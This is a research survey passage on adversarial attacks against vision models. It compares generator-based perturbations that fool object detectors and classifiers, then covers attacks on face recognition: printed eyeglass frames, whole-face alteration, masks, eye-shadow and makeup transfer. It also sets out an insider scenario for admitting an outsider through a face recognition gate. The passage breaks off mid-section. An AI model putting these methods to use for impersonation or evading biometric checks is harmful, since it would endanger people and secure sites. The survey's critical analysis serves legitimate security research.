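Training a generator mattered too. Nakka and Salzmann used the same feature loss in PGD, the per-image attack, with ten steps for each photograph. The resulting images fooled other classifiers 41.8% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the generator, although both attacks almost always fooled the surrogate. Finding patterns that work on many images therefore seems to help transfer. However, ten plain PGD steps are a weak baseline, and newer per-image attacks do much better.

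### Results on SSD detectors

To test detectors, Nakka and Salzmann altered the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC with a budget of 16 and ran SSD on them with four backbones. The generators had trained only against ImageNet classifiers. The next table gives mAP in percent for generators trained on ImageNet photographs with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate.

| SSD backbone | Original images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
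|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.1 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 6.4 |
| EfficientNet | 61.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 55.4 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 2.9 |

None of these detectors has a DenseNet backbone, so the attack transferred to both a new task and new backbones. It did more damage to the SSD with VGG-16 than an LTP generator trained against VGG-16, which left that detector at 8.3. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations transferred best between models with the same backbone, but a shared backbone evidently isn't required.

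GAP and CDA attack class scores, and they also cost the detectors most of their accuracy. Attacking the middle layers therefore makes the transfer stronger but isn't what makes it possible. The size of the advantage depends on the training images. This is the average mAP over all four detectors and five surrogates:

| Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
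| Paintings | 21.2 | 19.8 | 10.5 |
| Comics | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |

LTP weakens very little when it trains on paintings or comics, while the other two methods become clearly weaker. When trained on photographs with VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA does slightly better than LTP (9.7 against 10.2).

LTP's best generator left the SSD with VGG-16 at 4.7% mAP. UEA left SSD300 at 20%, even though it had trained against a detector with the same VGG-16 backbone. LTP also stayed within a strict budget of 16, which UEA's changes far exceed.

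However, the two tests may count detections differently. Nakka and Salzmann ignored every detection with a confidence below 0.5. If an attack lowers the confidence of a correct box from 0.9 to 0.4, that box no longer counts toward their score. Many evaluations keep such boxes, which would make the same attack look weaker.

All four victims were also SSD detectors with convolutional backbones. If those backbones started out as ImageNet classifiers, as is common, the victims may have inherited many of the features that the generator learned to disturb. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues more broadly that the popular way of testing transferable attacks assumes prior knowledge that violates the black-box setting. It proposes tests that don't give the attacker this knowledge.

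### One pattern for every image

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), mostly at Beijing Institute of Technology with a co-author at Liverpool John Moores University, used classifiers to attack detectors before LTP did. In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, they trained generators to produce universal perturbations. Despite the title, they tested the perturbations on everyday photographs from COCO and PASCAL VOC, not on driving footage.

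They followed GAP's method, which turns random noise into a single pattern for all images, and trained on ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 20. The loss pushes the classifier towards its least likely label for each photograph. The surrogate classifiers were DenseNet-169, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

The finished pattern is smaller than most photographs, so Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of covering the whole image. They either stretched the pattern or repeated it like bathroom tiles and cut off the excess. They tested YOLOv3 on the COCO validation set, which has more than 40,000 images, and Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. These are the lowest mAP scores they reached with a ResNet-style generator, in percent:

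| Surrogate | YOLOv3, stretched | YOLOv3, tiled | Faster R-CNN, stretched | Faster R-CNN, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40.9 | 40.9 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 24.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 39.7 | 26.3 |
| VGG-19 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 36.3 | 30.9 |

Tiling works better in every row, probably because it keeps the texture at the scale the generator learned. Stretching makes the texture coarser, so it may no longer trigger the same filters. This fits Chow and colleagues' suspicion that enlarging UEA's images weakened them. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the attack sometimes changes a label, such as from teddy bear to dog, but more often makes the detector miss objects.

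The table somewhat overstates how well the generators work, because each entry is the best of six results on the test images. Zhang and colleagues trained each generator on 10, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 ImageNet classes. Training on more classes didn't help. With DenseNet-169 and tiling, the pattern from 50 classes lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 45.4 points, while the pattern from all 1,000 lowered it by only 21.1.

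A second generator design, a recursive U-Net, gave nearly the same results regardless of training set or surrogate. With either DenseNet-169 or VGG-16 as the surrogate, its tiled patterns lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 34.7 points and YOLOv3's by 17.9 points for all six training sets. The figures for VGG-19 differed by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the recursive architecture, but it seems more likely that the generator settled on almost the same pattern whatever it trained on. If so, a pattern that depends little on any particular classifier can lower Faster R-CNN's score about three quarters as much as the best learned pattern. The study doesn't compare the patterns with plain noise or simple textures, which would show how much the training adds.

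Despite these doubts, the experiment complements the LTP tests because it covers a two-stage detector and a YOLO model. Both kinds were vulnerable to patterns from classifiers.

### Features from transformers

LTP's surrogates are convolutional networks trained with labels, while DSVA, a newer generator, uses two vision transformers trained without labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses DINO, which was trained to match different views of the same picture, and MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture. DINO's features capture mainly shape and structure, and MAE's capture more local texture.

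A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes three vectors for each patch in every layer: a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch should draw on the others, and then combines the values accordingly. DSVA attacks the keys $k$ in DINO and the queries $q$ in MAE, both in the next-to-last layer. Leaving out a weighting that emphasises the patches that get the most attention, the generator minimises

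$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} \cos\big(k(x), k(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cos\big(q(x), q(x')\big).$$

Training took about seven hours on one graphics card. With a budget of 10, DSVA fooled two transformers, Swin-B on 59.8% of photographs and PiT-B on 50.5%. A CDA generator trained against the convolutional VGG-19 fooled Swin-B on 16.5% and PiT-B on 9.5%.

However, much of that gap comes from using a transformer as the surrogate, not from learning without labels. When Wu and colleagues trained CDA against an ordinary transformer classifier, it reached 62.1% on Swin-B and 59.7% on PiT-B, slightly better than DSVA on both. DSVA beat this version of CDA on the other ten victims, though on one by only 0.01 points. All twelve victims were classifiers, so the experiment does not show whether transformer features would help against detectors with transformer backbones, where UEA did badly.

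### Generators in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues include LTP, CDA (listed as CDTP) and DSVA in their 2026 benchmark, TransferAttack, with a budget of 16. LTP had the highest average success rate of the seven generators in the benchmark.

The table compares them with several per-image attacks. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when changed slightly, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, and OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. The averages cover all 13 victims, including those not shown.

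| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP (generator) | 99.8 | 53.5 | 94.1 | 41.1 | 26.0 | 75.1 |
| CDA (generator) | 99.2 | 38.3 | 68.7 | 42.1 | 32.5 | 69.6 |
| DSVA (generator) | 90.3 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 58.5 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 77.5 |
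| DRA | 96.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

CDA fools VGG-16 on nearly every image but ViT on only 38.3%. LTP does better on ViT and much better on Swin. In the benchmark, DSVA trails CDA on Swin by almost 16 points, but in tests by Wu and colleagues it led CDA trained on convolutional surrogates by at least 33 points on Swin-B. The budgets differ, and the surrogates and exact victim models may differ too, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

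LTP remains competitive for an attack from 2021. Only five of the many per-image methods in the benchmark have a higher average, though the best of these are well ahead, particularly on transformers and defended systems. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing different kinds of attack directly, partly because an attacker can combine them. They also note that many recent per-image attacks are stronger because they compute gradients on many copies of each image, which makes them slower.

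Generators also score below the best per-image method in targeted attacks. TTP, the generator that imitates the target class, averaged 29.9%. M3D, which trains a generator to fool two classifiers and reduce the disagreement between them, averaged 46.8%. The best per-image method, L2T, reached 56.6%.

The benchmark measures only image classification. Its success rates can suggest which generators might be worth trying against detectors, but they aren't evidence that any of them would fool a detector.

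### Adversarial training and purification

The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including photographs that the model would have misclassified without an attack. Such photographs probably account for most of I-FGSM's 39.7% score on the adversarially trained model in the table, since I-FGSM transfers poorly to the other victim models. LTP scores 41.1% on the same model, only 1.4 points more, so it may add almost no errors.

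Nakka and Salzmann's own test avoids this problem by measuring how much the attack increases a classifier's error rate. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate and a budget of 16, LTP added only 3.3 percentage points of error on a ResNet-50 trained on PGD attacks, but 33.7 points on a group of Inception networks with an older form of adversarial training.

DSVA shows the same divide. It fooled six older defended networks on 52.5% to 89.1% of images with a budget of 10. It fooled eight networks with stronger defences on only 12.0% to 24.5% of images, even though Wu and colleagues raised the budget to 16. An attack's reported success against adversarially trained models can therefore vary widely depending on which models a paper includes.

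The strong defences reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. The ResNet-50 in Nakka and Salzmann's test mislabelled 53.7% of them, a rate they consider too high for practical use. Adversarial training also does not stop every current attack. In the benchmark, OPS made the adversarially trained model give a chosen wrong label 45.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% each for TTP and M3D.

Purification cleans the image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. DiffPure adds noise to mask much of the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a network that can turn noise into realistic pictures, to restore a plausible photograph without the perturbation. LTP's success rate drops to 26.0% against DiffPure, but remains at 97.3% against HGD, which trains a network to remove adversarial noise directly.

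DSVA succeeds more often than LTP against DiffPure, but against another purifier, NRP, it succeeds only 15.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for LTP. A purifier that stops one generator may therefore not stop another. DiffPure works much better against the generators than against OPS, the best per-image attack, which succeeds 88.9% of the time.

### A newer generator tested on detection

Most recent generator papers still test only classification, but *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests object detection and segmentation. Its method changes what happens inside the generator instead of introducing another loss on the surrogate's features.

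The generators in this family pass the image through six intermediate blocks. Jeong and colleagues found that the early blocks preserve the outlines of objects and the later ones blur them, which can spread the perturbation onto the background. They therefore keep a second copy of the generator, called the teacher, whose weights $\theta'$ are a slowly moving average of the trained generator's weights $\theta$:

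$$\theta' \leftarrow \eta\, \theta' + (1 - \eta)\, \theta.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.99, for example, each update moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the current generator. An extra loss term penalises the generator when its early features differ too much from the teacher's. This keeps the outlines stable during training, so the later blocks can concentrate the perturbation on the object. An attacker can add the term to CDA, LTP and similar attacks without slowing the finished generator.

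Jeong and colleagues report consistent improvements in transfer across classifiers, image domains and tasks, but their explanation fits some attacks better than others. They measured how much the match between the generator's features and the object's outline varied from block to block. The new term reduced this variation from 2.77 to 1.51 for CDA but increased it from 2.59 to 2.98 for LTP, so any improvement in LTP must have some other cause.

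Jeong and colleagues also point out a flaw in the fooling rate, which counts any changed label as a success. If a classifier mistakes a cormorant for an albatross and the perturbation changes the label to "cormorant", the attack has corrected a mistake but still raises the fooling rate. They report such cases separately as the accidental correction rate, the share of originally misclassified images that the model classifies correctly after the attack. Their attack success rate includes only images that the model classified correctly beforehand. This also removes the inflated baseline that makes the benchmark's figures for adversarially trained models hard to interpret.

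## Eyeglass frames and altered faces: early generators against face recognition

Most face recognition systems compare embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so generators built to fool them usually have a training loss based on the cosine similarity between face embeddings.

### Losses that compare faces

Let $F(x)$ be the embedding of a photograph $x$, $x'$ the altered version, and $y$ a photograph of the target identity. The usual losses for dodging and impersonation are

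$$L_{\text{dodge}} = \cos\big(F(x), F(x')\big), \qquad L_{\text{imp}} = 1 - \cos\big(F(y), F(x')\big).$$

Suppose Anna's altered photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to her original and 0.1 to Ben's photograph, and the threshold is 0.3. The dodging loss is 0.6, and the attack succeeds once it falls below 0.3. The impersonation loss is 0.9, and the attack succeeds once it falls below 0.7. Impersonation is usually harder because it has to move the embedding towards Ben's, while dodging can move it in almost any direction away from Anna's.

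The dodging loss also has zero gradient when optimization starts from an unaltered photograph, because the photograph's similarity to itself is 1, the maximum. A generator avoids this problem because its random starting weights already change the picture a little.

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, call dodging "obfuscation". They call attacks with a trained generator "semi-white-box", because the attacker needs a model's parameters to train the generator but not to use it. The term doesn't distinguish attacks on the model used in training from attacks on a different model, and the results below depend heavily on this difference.

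### Drawing eyeglass frames

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained generators called adversarial generative nets (AGNs) to draw eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. An AGN takes 25 random numbers as input, rather than a photograph, and turns them into a color pattern for a frame of fixed shape. Software then pastes the frame onto an image of the attacker's face. The pattern can use strong colors, as long as it looks like something a shop might sell.

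The victims in this work did choose from a fixed list. Sharif and colleagues took two existing face networks, VGG and OpenFace, and added a small classifier on top of each one's embeddings. They made one version of each that recognises 10 people and another that recognises 143. For dodging, the generator tries to increase the total probability of all the wrong people minus the probability $p_x$ of the attacker. Because probabilities sum to one, this is just

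$$(1 - p_x) - p_x = 1 - 2p_x.$$

For impersonation, the same reasoning gives $2p_t - 1$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target.

Sharif and colleagues collected 26,520 images from web searches to train the generator on real frames, and kept 8,340 that showed eyeglasses on a white background. They transferred the pattern from each image onto their frame shape twice, which gave 16,680 training images, and limited the colors to those their printer could reproduce. They trained an ordinary GAN on these images, then added the face classifier and gave its gradient three times the weight of the discriminator's. They stopped training as soon as the frames fooled the classifier, because longer training produced frames that stood out.

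Each attack needs its own generator, trained for one attacker and, for impersonation, one target. The generator can then produce many different frames, but it lacks the main advantage of UEA and CDA, which can alter any new picture without more training.

In digital tests, the frames let attackers dodge recognition every time on all four networks. Impersonation succeeded every time on the 10-person networks and 88% to 90% of the time on the larger ones. A detector trained to spot adversarial images didn't help, since the generator could learn to fool it too. However, the group's 2016 attack, which adjusts the frame's colors directly, did about as well in these tests, so the generator's advantage was mostly that its frames looked more realistic.

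To measure realism, Sharif and colleagues showed frames to 301 people online and asked whether each design was real or generated by an algorithm. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 49% of the AGN designs from the digital tests and 31% of the designs from the 2016 attack. Participants saw only flat pictures of the frames, so the study didn't test whether a guard would notice someone wearing them.

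### Printed frames on real faces

Three members of the team then wore the frames. They printed the patterns on glossy paper, attached them to 3D-printed glasses, and filmed themselves moving their heads in a room with controlled lighting. To prepare for this, they had trained the generator on 45 photographs of each wearer in different poses.

On average, the classifier failed to recognise the wearer in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 attack. Impersonation succeeded in an average of 68% of frames, compared with 31% in 2016. The 68% overstates the attack's success, because when an attempt failed, the team picked another target at random. The 12 reported results come from 22 targets, and counting the ten abandoned targets as zero would lower the average to about 37%. In one of the 12 reported results, the attack fooled the classifier in only 3% of frames.

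The frames also worked under lighting from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. This required a model of how light changes the printed colors. Without it, one wearer's average dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. On the VGG networks, turning the head 10 degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success.

Sharif and colleagues also made frames that other people could use. They trained generators on 100 of the 143 people and selected ten designs. For at least 92% of the remaining people, one of the ten was enough to dodge recognition. These shared designs looked less natural, and participants judged only 38% of them to be real.

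The attack was white-box, but the team also tested whether eyeglasses made for dodging one network fooled the other. The reported results cover only video frames that had already fooled the original network.

| Frames made against | Tested on | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 44% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 52% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10% | 28% |
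| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 12% | 20% |

Frames made to fool VGG also fooled OpenFace much more often than the reverse, but OpenFace was also easier to fool. Frames from a generator trained without any attack caused the 143-person OpenFace network to misidentify the wearer 22% of the time, compared with 5% for VGG. There was no transfer test for impersonation.

### A3GN: altering the whole face

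A generator that changes the whole face can alter more of the image than one that only draws eyeglass frames. Most generators are designed to keep their changes small, but *Adversarial Image Translation*, a 2019 paper, drops the limit on their size and translates the person's whole appearance.

*Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (Song, Wu and Yang, 2018) introduces A3GN, a generator for impersonation. An encoder compresses a photograph of the target into a short code, and the generator combines this code with the attacker's photograph. A discriminator classifies the result as real or fake. The paper describes a face recognition model as a "third player" alongside the generator and discriminator, but its weights stay fixed, so it works like the surrogates in earlier sections.

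The generator's loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 10\, L_{\text{rec}} + 10\, L_{\text{imp}}.$$

A second generator reconstructs the original face from the altered one, and the reconstruction term $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how much the result differs from the original. This encourages the first generator to preserve information about the original face, but it doesn't directly limit how different the altered face looks.

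Song and colleagues tested A3GN on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 photographs from the web. The surrogate and the victim were both ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, with a match threshold of 0.45. Of the altered faces, 98.9% matched a photograph of the target that the generator hadn't received. The attack raised the average similarity from 0.02 to 0.55.

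The changes were often visible. Only about 5% of the altered photographs scored above 0.9 for structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, and the faces took on some of the target's features, particularly around the nose and eyes. Song and colleagues argue that SSIM is a poor measure of what people notice, but they didn't test the images on viewers. Each trained model can impersonate only one person.

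A3GN transferred poorly. Song and colleagues report the success rate averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, which works out to roughly the average similarity. On ArcFace it was 56%. On three models that played no part in training, it was 18%, 12% and 9%, so the typical altered face had a similarity to the target of less than 0.2. (They also report that similarity rose by 0.297 on the last of these models, which is hard to reconcile with a final average of about 0.09.)

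### AdvFaces: a small mask and one surrogate

Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, made transfer an explicit goal. Their generator outputs a mask $G(x)$, which they add to the photograph. For impersonation it also takes a photograph of the target as input, so one trained generator can handle any target from a single picture. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + 10\, L_{\text{identity}} + \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(\epsilon, \|G(x)\|_2\big),$$

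where $L_{\text{identity}}$ is the dodging or impersonation loss from above. The last term, like AdvGAN's, penalises the mask only when its size exceeds $\epsilon$. Deb and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 3 for dodging and 8 for impersonation, because impersonation needs larger changes.

Deb and colleagues trained their generator on about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people, with FaceNet as the only surrogate, and tested it on LFW. The mask mostly changed the eyebrows, eyes and nose. The victims included two unnamed commercial products. The table compares the generator's success rates, in percent, with those of PGD, the iterative per-image attack, at a false-accept rate of 0.1%.

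| Victim | Dodging, AdvFaces | Dodging, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (surrogate) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 20.9 | 76.8 |
| SphereFace | 97.2 | 99.3 | 20.2 | 9.0 |
| ArcFace | 64.5 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Commercial product A | 83.0 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Commercial product B | 60.7 | 1.5 | 19.9 | 12.5 |

For dodging, AdvFaces transfers far better than PGD to the last three victims, and its images look much more like the originals, with an average SSIM of 0.95 compared with 0.29. It also takes 0.01 seconds per image instead of about 12. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, however, because Deb and colleagues used a version written for impersonation. It targeted a random other person, although dodging only requires moving away from the original.

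When impersonating, AdvFaces succeeds about 20% of the time on every model, including the one it trained against, so poor transfer can't be the main cause of the low rate. PGD reaches 76.8% on FaceNet, the surrogate, so that model is not hard to fool. The generator apparently never learned to imitate arbitrary people well.

Deb and colleagues also tested A3GN, which succeeded at impersonation only 6% of the time on FaceNet and 8% to 17% of the time on the other models. They wrote their own version because there was no public code. They couldn't get the reconstruction loss to work, so they replaced it with a simpler one. Since the original had almost always succeeded on its own surrogate, the low success rates are probably due more to the new version than to A3GN itself.

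### Why transfer differs between face models

Developers commonly train face models to identify the people in a training set, then discard the final layer, which produces the class scores, and keep the embeddings. An attacker could therefore attack a surrogate's class scores, as with a photo classifier. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, tested whether this works as well as attacking embeddings.

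They used per-image attacks with a budget of 10, not a generator. They paired 100 source photographs with 100 target photographs, and tried to make each source match each target. The surrogates and victims were four ResNet-50 models trained on different collections of faces. These are the average success rates over all 12 combinations of different models:

| Attack | One step | About 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
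| Class scores | 5.5% | 11.2% |
| Embeddings | 13.1% | 27.8% |

Attacking embeddings more than doubles the success rate. Zhong and Deng suggest that face models trained on different people have few classes in common but more similar embeddings. Two ImageNet classifiers use the same 1,000 labels, so a push towards "zebra" means the same thing in both. If one face model has learned to recognise Anna and another hasn't, a push towards "Anna" has no exact counterpart in the second.

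More steps also help here, whereas going from one step to ten made transfer worse in the 2026 benchmark of attacks on photo classifiers. The difference may be due more to the attacks' goal than to faces, since these are impersonation attacks and the benchmark's figures were for untargeted ones.

Even with embeddings, success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. Attacks made with a surrogate trained on VGGFace2 succeeded against the other models 32% to 66% of the time, compared with only 5% to 11% for one trained on the smaller CASIA-WebFace. AdvFaces and A3GN trained their generators on CASIA-WebFace, but the surrogate's training data is a separate choice. Architecture also mattered. Attacks succeeded 40% to 52% of the time when transferred between ResNet-50 and the closely related SENet-50, but only 4% of the time when transferred from the compact MobileNet to Inception-ResNet.

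Attacks made with a single surrogate can still transfer well. Zhong and Deng's own method, DFANet, randomly sets some of the surrogate's internal outputs to zero at every step, about 10% of them for ResNet-50. Each step therefore attacks a slightly different network, so the perturbation can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Combined with momentum and random changes to the image, DFANet raised the success rates for transfer between the four models to 64–97%. The combined attack took 1,500 steps per image.

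Zhong and Deng then used such attacks to alter 4,069 photographs in LFW. On the standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, the alterations reduced the accuracy of services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++ from 97–99% to 69–74%. Guessing would give 50%. Adversarial training helped more than the other defences they tried, raising one model's accuracy on the altered photographs from 54% to 82%.

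### AdvFaceGAN: more surrogates and two identities

In *AdvFaceGAN*, Huang et al. (2025) kept the added mask from AdvFaces but trained against eight face models instead of one. They also trained the generator for an unusual goal, making a face that matches two people at once.

In this scenario, an employee wants to let an outsider through a face recognition gate. The employee alters a photograph of the outsider so that it also matches the employee, then submits it to the company's database. The photograph passes the automatic check because it matches the employee's existing photographs, and the gate then admits the outsider as the employee. Checks at the camera for masks and replayed videos don't catch the outsider, who shows their own face. But the altered photograph still looks like the outsider, so the plan fails if the administrator knows what the employee looks like.

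The generator's loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + L_{\text{size}} + 20\, L_{\text{structure}} + 10\,\big(L_{\text{target}} + \eta\, L_{\text{source}}\big).$$

- $L_{\text{GAN}}$ comes from a discriminator. It uses a variant of GAN training that gives steadier gradients.
- $L_{\text{size}}$ penalises masks whose $L_2$ norm exceeds a limit, as in AdvFaces. Huang et al. set the limit to 5.
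- $L_{\text{structure}}$ penalises images whose SSIM to the original falls below 0.92.
- $L_{\text{target}}$ and $L_{\text{source}}$ reward similarity to the employee and to the outsider, using all the surrogates. The weight $\eta$ is 0.15.

When Huang et al. trained without the limits set by the size, structure and source terms, the generator replaced the outsider's face with the employee's. In one comparison, adding the source term lowered the average similarity to the target by only about 3 points (on a scale of 100) and raised the similarity to the source by 9.

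To see what the extra surrogates contribute, Huang et al. trained versions with different sets and tested impersonation on MobileFace, a model outside all of them:

| Surrogates | Training passes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet only | 1,490 | 69.5% |
| Four models | 1,490 | 91.4% |
| Six models | 1,490 | 91.8% |
| Eight models | 1,490 | 89.1% |
| Eight models | 2,490 | 92.3% |

Nearly all the gain comes from increasing the number of surrogates from one to four. Huang et al. attribute it to the different loss functions used to train the three added models. But those models also differ from FaceNet in architecture, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

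The main comparison paired 10 source faces with 100 targets. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, AdvFaceGAN's impersonation success rate against three models it had not trained against was 99.2% on MobileFace, 83.5% on SphereFace and 94.4% on CosFace. Another test used the images on three commercial services at a stricter false-accept rate of 0.01%. SiblingAttack is a recent per-image attack that also uses a model trained to recognise facial attributes. The SSIM values come from a separate comparison.

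| Attack | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.7% | 51.2% | 67.2% | 0.90 |
| AdvFaces | 21.6% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 0.92 |
| SiblingAttack | 82.0% | 85.2% | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| AdvFaceGAN | 79.3% | 76.5% | 89.8% | 0.94 |

AdvFaceGAN performs almost as well as SiblingAttack, makes changes that are much harder to see, and takes 0.25 seconds per image instead of 114. Training it took about five and a half days on a laptop. When success requires a match with both people, AdvFaceGAN reaches 58% to 68% on the three services, while SiblingAttack reaches 17% to 52%. AdvFaceGAN's lead there is unsurprising, because no other attack in the comparison was designed to produce the second match. Its lead over MI-FGSM is also partly due to the surrogate models, because MI-FGSM attacked only ArcFace.

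The results for AdvFaces need more caution. In one comparison by Huang et al., AdvFaces succeeds against MobileFace 95.6% of the time, and a per-image attack called TIP-IM succeeds 89.1% of the time. In another, the two figures are swapped, which suggests a labelling mistake. Either figure is far above the 20% to 24% that Deb and colleagues measured for impersonation. Huang et al. appear to have compared the altered face with the same photograph of the target that the generator received, which is easier than matching a different photograph, as Deb and colleagues required. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since A3GN lost less than one point when Song and colleagues switched to a different photograph.

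AdvFaceGAN often failed when the two people differed in gender or skin tone, and Huang et al. tested it only on digital images. Small masks keep a face looking natural but limit how well the attack transfers, especially with a single surrogate, while larger ones leave visible artefacts. In a version of AdvFaceGAN without the structure and source terms, raising the size limit from 4 to 5 increased the success rate on SphereFace from 79.5% to 87.2% but lowered SSIM from 0.94 to 0.91. Makeup can hide larger changes because people expect to see it on a face.

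## AMT-GAN: makeup that misleads face recognition

AMT-GAN (adversarial makeup transfer GAN) copies the makeup in one photograph onto the face in another, altering the makeup so that face recognition models match the face to a chosen third person. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, designed it for people who want to post photographs of themselves without letting strangers' software identify them, so the "attacker" here is usually the owner of the photograph. The method allows large changes to the image and makes them look like makeup.

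### Adv-Makeup: eye shadow only

In an earlier system, *Adv-Makeup* (2021), Yin, Wang and colleagues changed only the area around the eyes. They chose eye shadow because it is common, comes in many styles and covers a region that face recognition relies on. An attacker can also wear it, unlike noise spread over a whole photograph.

Software first aligns the face and cuts out the eye region. A generator repaints this region, and a discriminator compares the result with real eye makeup. Pasting the region back would leave a visible seam, so Yin and colleagues add three loss terms to blend it in. One compares the differences between neighboring pixels, which keeps the detail of the eye shadow while shifting its overall color towards the surrounding skin. The other two use the features of a VGG-16 classifier to preserve the content of the eye region and match its style to the rest of the face.

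The attack loss $T$ is the usual one for impersonation, one minus the similarity to a photograph $z$ of the target identity. To improve transfer, Yin and colleagues use meta-learning, which here means practising on a model that the generator hasn't just trained against. They train with three surrogates and set one aside at random in each round. For each of the other two, they take a trial step,

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta T_i(\theta),$$

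and check how well the generator with these trial weights fools the surrogate they set aside. The real update then lowers

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \big[ T_i(\theta) + T_3(\theta'_i) \big],$$

together with the blending and realism terms. Suppose a trial step raises the similarity to the target from 0.20 to 0.30 on one surrogate but lowers it from 0.20 to 0.15 on the one set aside. $T_3$ then rises from 0.80 to 0.85, which discourages steps of that kind.

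Yin and colleagues used four face recognition models, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. They trained against three and tested on the fourth, holding out each model in turn. The test photographs came from LFW and from LADN, a collection of faces with and without makeup. The table gives impersonation success rates in percent, at thresholds meant to give a false-accept rate of 1%. For a fair comparison, they restricted MI-FGSM, the momentum method, to changing the eye region.

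| Photographs | Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | MI-FGSM | 4.8 | 16.2 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| LFW | Adv-Makeup without meta-learning | 5.2 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| LFW | Adv-Makeup | 7.6 | 17.2 | 6.0 | 22.0 |
| LADN | MI-FGSM | 13.4 | 40.9 | 9.7 | 52.4 |
| LADN | Adv-Makeup without meta-learning | 21.4 | 56.2 | 32.6 | 61.6 |
| LADN | Adv-Makeup | 23.3 | 59.1 | 33.2 | 63.7 |

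Meta-learning raises the success rate by at most 3 points over ordinary training against all three surrogates. On LADN, the generator beats MI-FGSM by 8 to 23 points even without meta-learning, so most of its advantage there comes from other parts of the method. Success is much lower on LFW. Yin and colleagues note that most LFW photographs are low quality. The generator had also learned its eye shadow from LADN's makeup photographs.

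Twenty people also wore the eye shadow as printed temporary tattoos to impersonate 20 others. The tattoos fooled the commercial services Face++ and Microsoft clearly more often than printed eyeglass frames or a sticker on a hat did.

### Copying a whole makeup style

AMT-GAN changes the lips and skin as well as the eyes. Its generator takes two photographs, a source $x$ and a makeup reference $y$, and outputs $G(x, y)$, the source face with the reference makeup. For example, if the source is Anna and the reference is a model wearing red lipstick, the output should look to people like Anna in red lipstick, but face recognition should match it to the target, Ben. Each generator is trained for one target, so it can imitate only that person, but it accepts any source and reference.

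Anna has probably never posed in exactly this makeup, so there is no correct output to train on. A discriminator can check that the output looks like a face wearing makeup, but the generator could pass that check by drawing somebody else. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes the usual remedy, cycle consistency, which requires an image that has been converted and then converted back to match the original. A generator that replaced Anna with another woman would have trouble recovering Anna's face on the way back.

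In makeup transfer, the same generator can do both conversions. On the return trip, the original photograph serves as the reference for how the face looked before:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \| G(G(x, y),\, x) - x \|_1,$$

where the $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute differences between pixel values.

### Why the way back breaks

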